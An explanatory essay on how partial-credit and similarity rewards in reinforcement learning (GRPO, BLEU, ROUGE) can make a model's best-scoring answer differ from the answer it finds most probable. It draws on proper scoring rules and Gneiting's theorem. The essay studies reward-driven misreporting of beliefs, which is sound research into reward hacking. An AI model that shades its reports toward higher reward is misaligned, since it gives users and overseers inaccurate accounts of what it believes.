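# When rewarding nearly correct answers gives a model a reason to misreport its beliefs

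## How partial credit can favour an answer the model does not believe

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers train most current ones partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest grading scheme, exact-match reward, gives full reward to the correct answer or an equivalent one and nothing to any other. Other schemes give partial credit, which is some of the reward for an answer that is wrong or incomplete but close. Partial credit often makes training easier, but when the model is unsure, it can give the highest expected reward to an answer other than the one the model thinks is most likely to be right.

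A model's *belief* about a question is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The *most probable answer*, or mode, is the one with the highest probability. The *report* is what the model outputs and the grader scores, which may be a bare answer, an answer with a stated confidence, or a list of probabilities. A report's *expected reward* is the average of the rewards it would earn in each possible case, weighted by the probability the model gives that case. The *best report* is the one with the highest expected reward. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent a system's beliefs as a probability model of the world and leave the philosophical dispute open. The arithmetic below doesn't assume any fuller sense of belief either.

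Much recent work trains models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, often eight or sixteen. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and caps how far any single step can move the model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at a maths problem that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the two wrong ones less likely.

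### Two questions about a year

Suppose someone asks a model when a building opened. The model gives 1912 a probability of 0.40, 1921 a probability of 0.35 and 1922 a probability of 0.25. The grader awards 1 point for the exact year and 0.5 points for any other year within two years of it.

| Answer | Reward if 1912 is true (0.40) | Reward if 1921 is true (0.35) | Reward if 1922 is true (0.25) | Expected reward |
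|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1921 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1922 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.425 |

Answering 1921 gives the highest expected credit, although the model gives 1912 a higher probability of being correct (0.40, against 0.35 for 1921). The answers 1921 and 1922 each receive half credit when the other is right, whereas 1912 has no neighbour among the candidates. This raises the expected credit for 1921 to 0.475, but the model still gives it only a 0.35 chance of being correct. Less than half credit can have the same effect. If a near miss receives credit *c*, the expected credit for 1921 is 0.35 + 0.25*c*, which exceeds the 0.40 for 1912 whenever *c* is more than 0.2.

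Partial credit can even favour an answer that the model is certain is wrong. Suppose the model is certain that the year is either 1920 or 1924, with probability 0.5 each, and the grader gives 1 for the exact year and 0.6 for a wrong answer within two years of it. Answering 1920 or 1924 earns 0.5 on average, because the two years are too far apart for either to earn partial credit when the other is right. Answering 1922 earns 0.6 whichever year is right. An answer like this, which lies between the candidates and close to each, is a compromise answer, and in this example any near-miss credit above 0.5 is enough to favour it.

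A model can assign probabilities to the year the building opened even though only one year is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. If the model faced a thousand questions on which its belief had the shape in the table, and its probabilities matched how often it turned out to be right, always giving the isolated, most probable year would earn about 400 points, while always giving the middle candidate would earn about 475. If the model knew the answers, it would earn the full thousand by stating them, and the conflict would disappear.

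### Why trainers give partial credit all the same

Exact-match reward avoids both results because, as a theorem establishes, only all-or-nothing credit always favours the most probable answer. People use other rewards mainly because of how GRPO learns. If every answer in a group scores 0, or every answer scores 1, no answer beats the group's average and the update does nothing.

On hard questions, most groups of answers are useless because they contain no contrast between right and wrong. If a model gets a question right with probability *p* and each group has *G* answers, the share of groups without that contrast is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). With eight answers per group, this share is under 1% when the model has a 50% chance of being right, about two-thirds when it has a 5% chance, and over 90% when it has a 1% chance.

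Practitioners run into this quickly. Verma's first serious run had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model and every attempt in every group failed. In another of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps gave no signal, and the model learned from the rest, where the average reward was 0.48. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within sixteen tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and relative test performance. The correlation fits the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will also get only wrong answers on more problems.

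Partial credit avoids the difficulty because two wrong answers can now earn different scores. Verma illustrates this with RefCOCO, a task in which the model reads a phrase such as "the red cup on the left" and must draw a rectangular bounding box around that object in an image. Two boxes almost never agree in every coordinate, so requiring an exact match would give nearly every attempt a score of zero. Verma instead set the reward to the area that the drawn box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. The reward rose from 0.321 at the start to a peak of 0.881 at step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. This shows that a model can learn from graded overlap. Verma reports no comparison run under exact match, so the claim that the model could not have learned that way rests on the argument about empty groups.

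Verma also considers this reward hard to game, because overlap cannot rise unless the model locates the object better. That seems right when the model has identified which object to look for. But when it is uncertain which of two cups is the target, it faces the same kind of choice as with 1920 and 1924.

Partial credit can also fail to help training for reasons unrelated to beliefs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines whether an output that meets only one of two required constraints should earn 0.5. If the model starts out much more likely to produce half-right outputs than fully right ones, the half reward can leave it stuck producing half-right ones. If it starts out about equally likely to meet either constraint, training tends to work well with or without partial credit.

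### What an honest report would be

Judging whether a model misreports requires knowing what it was supposed to report, and a question about a year leaves that open. Friedl and colleagues list several readings. The questioner may want the model's best guess, its probability for some or all of the values, or (where averaging makes sense) the value it expects on average. They adopt the best-guess reading, on which an answer is honest if the model gives no other value a higher probability. The honest answer is then 1912 in the first example and either 1920 or 1924 in the second. If the questioner had asked for an average, the honest answer to the second question would have been 1922. A model misreports when it departs from the honest answer to the question asked because another answer earns more reward, so whether a compromise answer is dishonest depends partly on what was asked.

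Three kinds of honest report matter most for trained models. The first gives only the most probable answer, such as "1912". The second adds a confidence, such as "1912, 40%". Damani and colleagues train models to give this second kind, partly because listing and scoring every possible answer is impractical when there are very many. The third and fullest kind gives the whole distribution, with a probability for each candidate. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, come close to this by training models to output several answers with a probability for each. In one of their examples, the model reports tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30 for an underweight patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood.

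Once a report contains probabilities, the grader needs a rule for scoring them, and statisticians have long known which rules reward honesty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives the standard definition. Let *Q* be the forecaster's real belief and *P* the distribution she states, and write S(*P*, *Q*) for the score she expects, given *Q*, from stating *P*. The rule is proper if S(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ S(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*, so she can't raise her expected score by stating something other than her real belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*, so stating anything else lowers her expected score.

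The best-known example is the Brier score. For one answer with one stated confidence, it is the squared gap between the confidence *q* and the outcome, coded 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so a trainer subtracts it from the reward. If the model's real probability is *p*, the penalty it expects is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model's stated probability *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when *q* = *p*. So a model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.40 has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 40% and 0.49 if it states 90%.

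The version for a whole distribution adds up the squared gaps over all the candidates. With the belief in the table, the expected penalty is 0.655 for stating 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and 1.2 for stating certainty in 1912. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) considers training the model's own probabilities of giving each answer. It notes that exact-match reward, by contrast, is highest when the model always gives the most probable answer, while a strictly proper score is highest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Exact match can therefore favour an honest best guess, but it gives the model no reason to convey how unsure it was.

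### Misreports, mistakes and guesses

A model can give a wrong answer without misreporting its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly signal offside and he rules accordingly, his call is false but honest. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct signal. He is also honest, because he says what he believes, even though the belief is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. It reserves the word "lying" for a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends someone to believe. The year examples show a departure from belief but no such intent, so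 they do not support a charge of lying.

If the building did open in 1921, the model that answered 1921 to get the near-miss credit was correct but still misreported its belief. Checking answers against the key would not reveal the misreport.

Guessing is a different problem, and exact-match reward is its usual source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. In the first year example, "1912" earns 0.40 on average under exact match and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses hides how unsure it is, but it still names the candidate it finds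 most probable. Partial credit keeps the incentive to guess and adds an incentive to name a different candidate.

### Reaching the best report without working it out

This can happen even if the model doesn't know the grading rule, calculate expected rewards or decide to shade its answers. In the first year example, suppose that the model's four attempts at questions of this shape are 1912, 1921, 1921 and 1922. Over many such questions, the group's average reward is about 0.444, while 1921 averages 0.475, 1922 averages 0.425 and 1912 averages 0.40. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average and doesn't use the model's belief, so it makes 1921 more common and pushes hardest against 1912. Dividing by the group's spread changes the sizes of these pushes, but 1921 still gains most.

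*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out rival views among researchers about how training shapes AI systems. On one view, powerful systems come to pursue reward for its own sake, while on another, reward only "chisels" habits that depend on context. The shift from 1912 to 1921 could occur on either view.

It may also not happen. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which makes a similar argument about graders that add up points, states that reasoning from expected reward concerns the objective and does not prove where training will end up. GRPO can reinforce only answers that appear among the model's attempts, and in the second year example, a model certain that the year is either 1920 or 1924 may never answer 1922. If it does so even occasionally, by mistake or because it learned to choose middle values on other questions, the reward favours that answer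 from then on.

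## Why only all-or-nothing credit always favours the most probable answer

In both year examples, partial credit moved the best report away from the most probable answer. Making the reward for near misses smaller, or having it fade more smoothly with distance, would not prevent this for every belief. Gneiting (2018) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that when a question has finitely many possible answers, exact-match reward is essentially the only one under which the most probable answer is always the best report, whatever the model believes. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, also credit the result to Lambert and Shoham (2009), whose *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* studied how to pay people for truthful replies.

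### Gneiting's proof

Gneiting uses losses instead of rewards. The possible answers are numbered from 1 to *k*, and L(*i*, *j*) is the loss for answering *i* when *j* is true. Exact-match reward becomes zero-one loss, which is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for any other. The best report is then the answer with the lowest expected loss.

The proof assumes that a correct answer never gets a larger penalty than a wrong one, and that in at least one case it gets a smaller penalty. This excludes only perverse graders and graders that ignore the answer. Gneiting also treats two penalty tables as the same if the only difference is that every penalty has been multiplied by the same positive number, which changes the unit, or shifted by an amount that depends only on the truth, such as a bonus for every attempt at a question whose answer turns out to be 1921. Neither change affects which answer is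 best. Together, they can make every correct answer's penalty 0 and the average penalty for wrong answers 1. GRPO also removes both differences. All the attempts in a group share one true answer, so subtracting the group's average removes the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit.

With two possible answers, only one number, *c*, is left to choose. The penalty is *c* for answering 1 when 2 is true, and 2 − *c* for answering 2 when 1 is true. If the model gives answer 1 a probability of *p*, the average penalty is (1 − *p*)*c* for answer 1 and *p*(2 − *c*) for answer 2, so answer 1 is at least as good when *p* ≥ *c*/2. The more probable answer always has the lower average penalty only if this cut-off is 1/2, which means that *c* = 1. If *c* were 0.8, a model that gave answer 1 a probability of 0.45 would do better to choose it, although answer 2 is more likely.

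With three answers, one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another. The two-answer argument still applies to each pair, because a belief can give the third answer no probability. So answering 1 when 2 is true must cost as much as answering 2 when 1 is true. Let this cost be *a*, let the cost for the pair 1 and 3 be *b*, and let the cost for the pair 2 and 3 be *d*, where *a* + *b* + *d* = 3. Gneiting's condition for answer 1 to be at least as good as answer 2 then rearranges to

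*a*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ≥ (*b* − *d*)*p*₃.

The left side depends on how much more probable answer 1 is than answer 2. The right side is the extra penalty that answer 1 risks by being further than answer 2 from answer 3. Suppose that *b* is larger than *d*, and that the model gives all three answers almost equal probability, with answer 1 slightly ahead. The left side is then close to zero and the right side is not, so answer 2 is the better report. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the same thing happens with answers 1 and 2 exchanged. So *b* must equal *d* if the most probable answer is always to be the best report. The same reasoning makes *a* equal to both, and each penalty is 1. In the first year example, 1921 is a better report than 1912 because the probability of 1912 would have to exceed that of 1921 by 0.125, half the probability of 1922, and it exceeds it by only 0.05.

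For four or more answers, Gneiting applies the three-answer result to every set of three. Within each set, all errors must carry the same penalty. Two sets that share a pair of answers must also have the same penalty, so the penalty is the same across the whole table, and the averaging makes it 1.

### A shorter proof from ties

A geometric argument for three or more answers is quicker, and it gives the exact form of the reward. Let R(*r*) be the list of rewards that answer *r* would earn, with one entry for each answer that might be true, and let e_*r* be the list with a 1 in *r*'s place and 0 elsewhere. The expected reward of *r* is the sum of the entries in R(*r*), each weighted by the model's probability that the corresponding answer is true.

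Suppose that a reward always favours the most probable answer. When two answers *r* and *t* tie for most probable, both must be best reports, so their expected rewards are equal. Take a belief split evenly between *r* and *t*. Equality there means that in the list R(*r*) − R(*t*), the entries for *r* and *t* cancel. Now move a little probability to a third answer, keeping *r* and *t* tied. The expected rewards must still be equal, so the entry for the third answer is zero. Hence

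R(*r*) − R(*t*) = λ(e_*r* − e_*t*)

for some number λ, which at this stage could differ from one pair to another.

For any three answers *r*, *t* and *u*, the differences R(*r*) − R(*t*), R(*t*) − R(*u*) and R(*u*) − R(*r*) add up to zero, because each list appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On the other side of the equation, the place for *r* contains the first pair's λ minus the last pair's, so those two are equal. The place for *t* shows in the same way that the first two are equal. All pairs therefore share one multiple, *c*. It follows that R(*r*) − *c*e_*r* is the same list for every answer. If *h* is that list, the reward for answering *r* when *y* is true is

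*c* × (1 if *r* = *y*, otherwise 0) + *h*(*y*).

This is exact-match reward, scaled by *c*, plus a term that depends only on the correct answer. *c* can't be negative, because a more probable answer must not have a lower expected reward. If *c* is zero, the reward doesn't depend on the model's answer.

Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, proved an equivalent result for a different problem, where nobody can check people's reports, so a payment can only compare one person's report with another's. The simplest scheme pays 1 if the two reports agree and 0 if they don't. This is exact match with the other person's report in place of the truth. Apart from the same two adjustments, it is the only scheme that keeps people honest whenever each person thinks the other is most likely to report what she herself observed.

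Under the formula, all wrong answers to the same question earn *h*(*y*), so a reward that always favours the most probable answer must give them the same score. Trainers use partial credit to give wrong answers different scores, so that GRPO can learn from a group of failures. If the report is a single bare answer and the reward depends only on that answer and the truth, no reward can both distinguish between wrong answers and always favour the most probable answer.

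### When the most probable answer stays best anyway

Gneiting's result implies that a reward with partial credit must favour the wrong report for some beliefs, but these may be rare. Frongillo and Witkowski note that if the probability people give their top answer always exceeds 0.6, several genuinely different payments keep them honest. Reducing the partial credit also narrows the range of beliefs for which the reward favours the wrong report. If the near-miss credit in the first year example were 0.05, the grader would favour 1921 over 1912 only when 1912 led by less than 0.05 times the probability of 1922, which is little more than one percentage point.

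A short calculation gives a safe region, a range of beliefs in which the most probable answer is sure to remain the best one to give. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns at most *s*, where *s* < 1. Suppose also that credit is symmetric, so answering 1921 when 1922 is true earns as much as answering 1922 when 1921 is true. Let *m* be the most probable answer, with probability *p* of at least 1/2, and let *r* be any other answer, with probability *q*.

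The worst case for *m* has two parts. First, *m* and *r* earn the full credit *s* when the other is right, which helps *r* more because *m* is likelier to be right. Second, whenever neither is right, *r* earns *s* and *m* earns nothing. The expected reward of *m* then exceeds that of *r* by

(*p* + *sq*) − (*q* + *sp* + *s*(1 − *p* − *q*)) = *p* − *s* − *q*(1 − 2*s*).

The difference is linear in *q*, so only the two ends of *q*'s range need checking. At *q* = 0 the difference is *p* − *s*. At *q* = 1 − *p*, the largest value *q* can take, it is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *s*). Neither is negative if *p* is at least 1/2 and at least *s*, so the most probable answer then stays best.

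In the second year example, *s* is 0.6, so the safe region starts at 0.6. The even split between 1920 and 1924 falls outside it, and the compromise answer, 1922, wins. If the model instead gave 1920 a probability of 0.65 and 1924 a probability of 0.35, answering 1920 would earn 0.65 and beat the compromise.

This bound depends on partial credit being symmetric. If *r* can earn *s* when *m* is true but *m* earns nothing when *r* is true, the most probable answer is guaranteed to maximise expected credit only if its probability is at least 1/(2 − *s*). For a maximum partial credit of 0.5, that raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3.

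A related result came much earlier from speech recognition, where an answer is a whole transcription of what someone said, and a transcription with one wrong word is better than one with six. *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* (Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues, 2005) showed that a transcription with a probability above 1/2 is always the best choice if the penalties form a metric. This means that they behave like distances: they are symmetric, and the penalty for confusing two transcriptions is never larger than the sum of the penalties for confusing each with a third. The penalties in the second year example break that last rule. Confusing 1920 with 1924 has a penalty of 1, but confusing either year with 1922 has a penalty of 0.4, and those two penalties add up to only 0.8. That is why 1922 can be the best answer there even when the model gives 1920 a probability of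 0.55.

When the most probable answer has a probability below 1/2, a metric cost and zero-one loss are not guaranteed to lead to the same decision. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) gives simple conditions under which they still do. Its simulations of text recognition support earlier findings that choosing by the metric cost brings considerable improvements when the initial error rate is high. This is a concern for language models because trainers most want to give partial credit on hard questions, where error rates are high.

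### Which questions allow truthful payment

Lambert and Shoham asked more broadly which multiple-choice questions about an uncertain event can be paired with a payment rule that makes the truthful option best. The respondent must choose exactly one option, and the payment depends on that choice and on what happens. The options need not be the possible outcomes. For example, "Is rain more likely than not?" is a question about the respondent's belief, but the payment can still depend only on the reply and the weather.

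*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) uses a triangle to represent beliefs about whether tomorrow's weather will be sun, rain or snow. Each point in the triangle is a belief. Each corner represents certainty in one kind of weather, and the centre gives each kind a probability of one third. A multiple-choice question divides the triangle into cells, one for each option, and the truthful answer is the option whose cell contains the belief. If the question is which weather is most likely, the three cells are four-sided, and each stretches from its own corner to the centre.

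As Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Lambert and Shoham showed that the questions that allow truthful payment are those whose cells form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each option has a point, called its site, and a number, called its weight. A belief belongs to the option for which the squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. With equal weights, each belief belongs to the option with the nearest site. A larger weight allows an option's cell to include beliefs further from its site. Equal weights and sites at the three corners produce the cells of the most-likely-weather question.

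Power diagrams appear here because expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Frongillo and Witkowski's construction uses the reward list R(*r*) as the site for *r* and its squared length as the weight. For a belief *p*,

‖*p* − R(*r*)‖² − ‖R(*r*)‖² = ‖*p*‖² − 2*p*·R(*r*),

where *p*·R(*r*) is the expected reward of *r*. The term ‖*p*‖² is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest value is the one with the highest expected reward.

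Partial credit moves the borders between cells. In the belief triangle for the first year example, the three cells meet at the centre under exact match. Half credit between 1921 and 1922 moves the meeting point towards the 1912 corner, to probabilities of 3/7 for 1912 and 2/7 for each of the others. In the strip between the old and new borders, 1912 is the most probable year but another year has a higher expected reward. This strip covers 1/21 of the triangle, or about 5%. In a triangle for 1920, 1922 and 1924 with the second example's credit of 0.6, the cell for 1922 grows from a third of the area to 60%. It reaches the opposite side, where 1922 has zero probability, and the reward favours a misreport in about 27% of the triangle. A real model's beliefs won't be spread evenly over a triangle, so these shares can be used to compare the two rewards but not to predict how often a model would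 misreport.

For some simple questions, no system of payments can make the truthful reply always the best one. Suppose someone asks a forecaster only whether some kind of weather is at least 60% likely. A forecaster who is certain of sun should reply "yes", and so should one who is certain of rain. If "yes" is the best reply for both, it is also best for a forecaster who gives sun and rain 50% each, because her expected payment for each reply is the average of theirs. But her truthful reply is "no". The problem disappears if forecasters choose between "sun", "rain", "snow" and "unsure", and receive 1 for the right weather, 0 for the wrong weather and 0.6 for "unsure".

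The same averaging shows that every cell must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two beliefs in a cell never leaves it. Convexity alone isn't enough. If sun and rain have equal expected payments at some belief, and rain and snow do too at that belief, then so do sun and snow. The three borders between those options, extended if necessary, must therefore pass through a common point or run parallel. Four convex cells can break this rule if three of them twist round the fourth like the blades of a camera shutter. Borgwardt and Frongillo give a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, that checks any proposed division of beliefs and finds suitable sites where they exist.

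### Answers on a continuous scale

Questions about a length or a temperature have no finite list of answers. If the probability is spread smoothly over a range, each exact value has probability zero, so exact match gives every report an expected reward of zero. The most probable answer then means the peak of the density, the curve that shows how the probability is spread. Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that no scoring function makes the peak the uniquely best report for every density.

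*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) explains that the original proof relies on densities with a very tall spike, so thin that almost no probability lies under it. No matter how many outcomes you inspect, you can't be certain that any of them came from near the spike. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler doubt that this argument matters much in applied work, where most densities are continuous or have a single peak. So they proved that the result holds even if every density is continuous and has only one peak.

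The proof takes two possible reports and an interval containing both. It compares two nearly flat densities over the interval, one with a slight peak at the first report and the other with a slight peak at the second. To reward honesty, the score must favour the first report on average under the first density, and the second report under the second. As both densities flatten towards the same uniform one, the two reports must, in the limit, have equal average scores over the interval. Because this holds for every interval that contains both reports, they must earn the same score for almost every outcome outside the gap between them, and further steps extend this to the gap itself. The score then hardly depends on the report, so it can't reward honesty.

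Statisticians can sometimes avoid such a result by asking for other quantities. For example, no score elicits a variance directly, but a forecaster can report the expected value and the expected square, which together determine the variance. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that no comparable method works for the peak of a density.

Language models write numbers with finitely many digits, so if a grader rounds the truth to match, Gneiting's finite theorem applies again. But the most probable answer then depends on the rounding. In the first example about years, the most probable year is 1912, but the most probable decade is the 1920s, with a probability of 0.60.

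A grader can also give all-or-nothing credit for a different question, which is whether the answer falls within a fixed tolerance of the truth. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this elicits the midpoint of the interval of the corresponding width that is most likely to contain the truth, and that essentially no other score does. With a tolerance of two years, 1921 and 1922 would each earn 0.60 on average, and 1912 would earn 0.40.

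### Whether a different reward merely asks a different question

This suggests the objection that the theorem is trivial. A grader who uses squared error is asking for the average, and one who uses absolute error is asking for the median, the value with half the probability on each side. On this view, a grader who gives half marks for near misses is also asking for something other than the most probable year, so a model that answers 1921 has answered the question it was set.

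Fissler (2018), in *The Elicitation Problem*, recommends choosing a score either because it reflects the real losses from errors or because it matches a named property of the forecaster's belief, and telling forecasters about it beforehand. If errors in a transcription matter in proportion to the number of wrong words, people want the transcription with the fewest expected errors, even if another is more probable as a whole. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) openly changes the question by asking workers to select every option they think could be correct. Gneiting quotes the statistician David Hand's view that zero-one loss "is rarely what users of classification methods really want".

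But the objection holds only if the question changes along with the reward. A person who asks when a building opened doesn't know about the half marks and will take "1921" as the model's best guess. In the first year example, raising the near-miss credit past 0.2 changes the best report, though the person's question stays the same. The question a reward implies may also be one nobody would think to ask.

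The theorem also has a practical consequence that the objection doesn't address. A trainer who wants the median can measure errors in years, in logarithms or on any other increasing scale, and so can reshape the reward to help training while the median remains the best report. A trainer who wants the most probable answer doesn't have this freedom, because all-or-nothing credit is the only suitable score. Brehmer and Gneiting call this uniqueness "a rather special situation", since other quantities in the literature usually have either no suitable score or many.

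Because the most probable answer often fails to minimise the actual loss, Gneiting concludes that it may be better to work with probabilities than with single answers. Given the probabilities of all three years, a reader who wants the most likely year can choose 1912, and one who only needs to be within two years can choose 1921.

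## Rewards for similar wording or similar meaning

Exact match works well for grading a year or a multiple-choice letter but badly for a translation or a paragraph of advice, because two people who say the same thing rarely choose the same words. Trainers who have a reference answer for each question therefore often reward an output for being similar to that answer, either in its words or in a numerical representation of its meaning.

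### How graders measure similarity

The best-known measure of shared wording is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Bleu* for scoring machine translation. A sentence has many correct translations that differ in word choice and order, so there is no single gold standard to compare with (Papineni, 2002, *Machine Translation Evaluation*). BLEU therefore measures how close a translation is to one or more professional translations.

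To compute it, the grader lists the output's single words and its runs of two, three and four consecutive words. For each length, it finds the share of runs that also appear in the reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so an output can't score well by repeating "the". This gives four shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄. Very short outputs could still score well, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty BP is 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. The score is

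BLEU = BP × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4).

If the reference is "the drug is not safe" and the output is "the drug is safe", the reference contains all four of the output's words, two of its three word pairs and one of its two three-word sequences, but not its full four-word sequence. The score depends on the product of these four shares, so a single zero makes it zero. This seldom matters when the grader pools the counts over a whole test set, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) did in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, but a trainer who scores single outputs has to smooth the counts. One common method adds one to the top and bottom of each share, which makes them 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their geometric mean is 0.71 and the brevity penalty is 0.78, so the output scores 0.55 even though it says the opposite of the reference.

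ROUGE is a family of similar measures, best known for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Trainers often use the F1 version, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the output's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the output. For "the drug is safe", these shares are 4/4 and 4/5, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.89. "This medicine is unsafe" agrees with the reference but shares only the word "is" with it, so it scores 0.22.

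The word "not" is thus worth only 0.11 of the reward. If the model gives "not safe" a probability of 0.8, the honest sentence has an expected ROUGE-1 score of 0.98 and its opposite has 0.91. If a group of attempts differed only in that word, GRPO would scale up this small gap when it divides by the standard deviation. But real attempts also differ in phrasing, which can easily change the score by more than 0.07. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) compares two English versions of a Chinese sentence about trade. In one, Guangdong exported high-tech products. The other has "Guangdong's high-tech products" and no verb. Both have a BLEU score of 26.4%.

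Other graders compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Graders usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This method can give credit to paraphrases that score poorly on word counts, but it can also give credit to different answers about related things.

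### The best report is a consensus

Under a similarity reward, the model's best report is the output closest on average to the references it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

Suppose a patient has abdominal pain, and the model gives "appendicitis" a probability of 0.4, "food poisoning" 0.3 and "lead poisoning" 0.3. Under ROUGE-1 F1, answering with one kind of poisoning earns 0.5 when the other is correct, because the names happen to share one of their two words. The expected reward is therefore 0.40 for "appendicitis" and 0.45 for either kind of poisoning. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a diagnosis to which it gives a lower probability than appendicitis.

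Engineers have deliberately used the same rule for decades, under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding. Decoding means choosing an output from a model's probabilities, and the risk is the expected loss. The method came from speech recognition, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation. For each Chinese sentence, they took the 1,000 best candidates from an existing system and chose the one with the lowest expected loss against the whole list, using 1 minus BLEU as the loss. They call the result a "consensus translation". If the loss is based on exact match instead, the rule returns the most probable output. Kumar and Byrne call that loss "very harsh" because a good translation that differs from the reference receives the same penalty as a poor one.

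The method became popular again after *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) examined how neural translation systems spread their probability across possible translations. Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. For text like the training data, the distinct translations covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. For Nepali and Sinhala text from another domain, they covered less than 1%. Earlier work had found that the single most probable translation is often an empty string, but in these samples the empty string appeared only about once in 1,000 draws, when it appeared at all. Rewarding only exact matches could therefore make the empty string the best report, even for a system able to translate the sentence.

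Eikema and Aziz then chose the consensus among 30 samples, using a similarity measure called METEOR. For the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, this scored 34.0 on familiar text and 26.0 on unfamiliar text, compared with 32.6 and 24.3 for beam search, the standard method of looking for the most probable output. For German it scored lower than beam search, with 22.7 against 23.1 and 34.4 against 37.1. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) found that quality rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405.

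In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned a copy around half the time, while the consensus was a copy less than 10% of the time. A copy may be quite probable, but it resembles none of the other candidates, so the rule rarely chooses it. The consensus was also less often a hallucination, meaning a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. But it took on the biases of the similarity measure. With BLEU, the translations were too short. They also contained too few rare words, because a word that appears in few samples has few matches.

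For a question of fact, this mechanism can help or hurt, because it drops an isolated candidate whether that candidate is a copying error or the most likely answer. "Appendicitis" above was isolated, as was 1912 in the first example about years.

Researchers still use minimum Bayes risk decoding with large language models. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, had four such models mark the errors in translations, sampled up to 256 sets of marks for each translation, and kept the set most similar to the rest. With enough samples and a suitable similarity measure, this located errors better than choosing the most probable set or taking a majority vote. They also trained a model to reproduce the consensus choices without the sampling. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, adapt the method to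 measures such as BLEU, whose value can change when the output and the reference are swapped.

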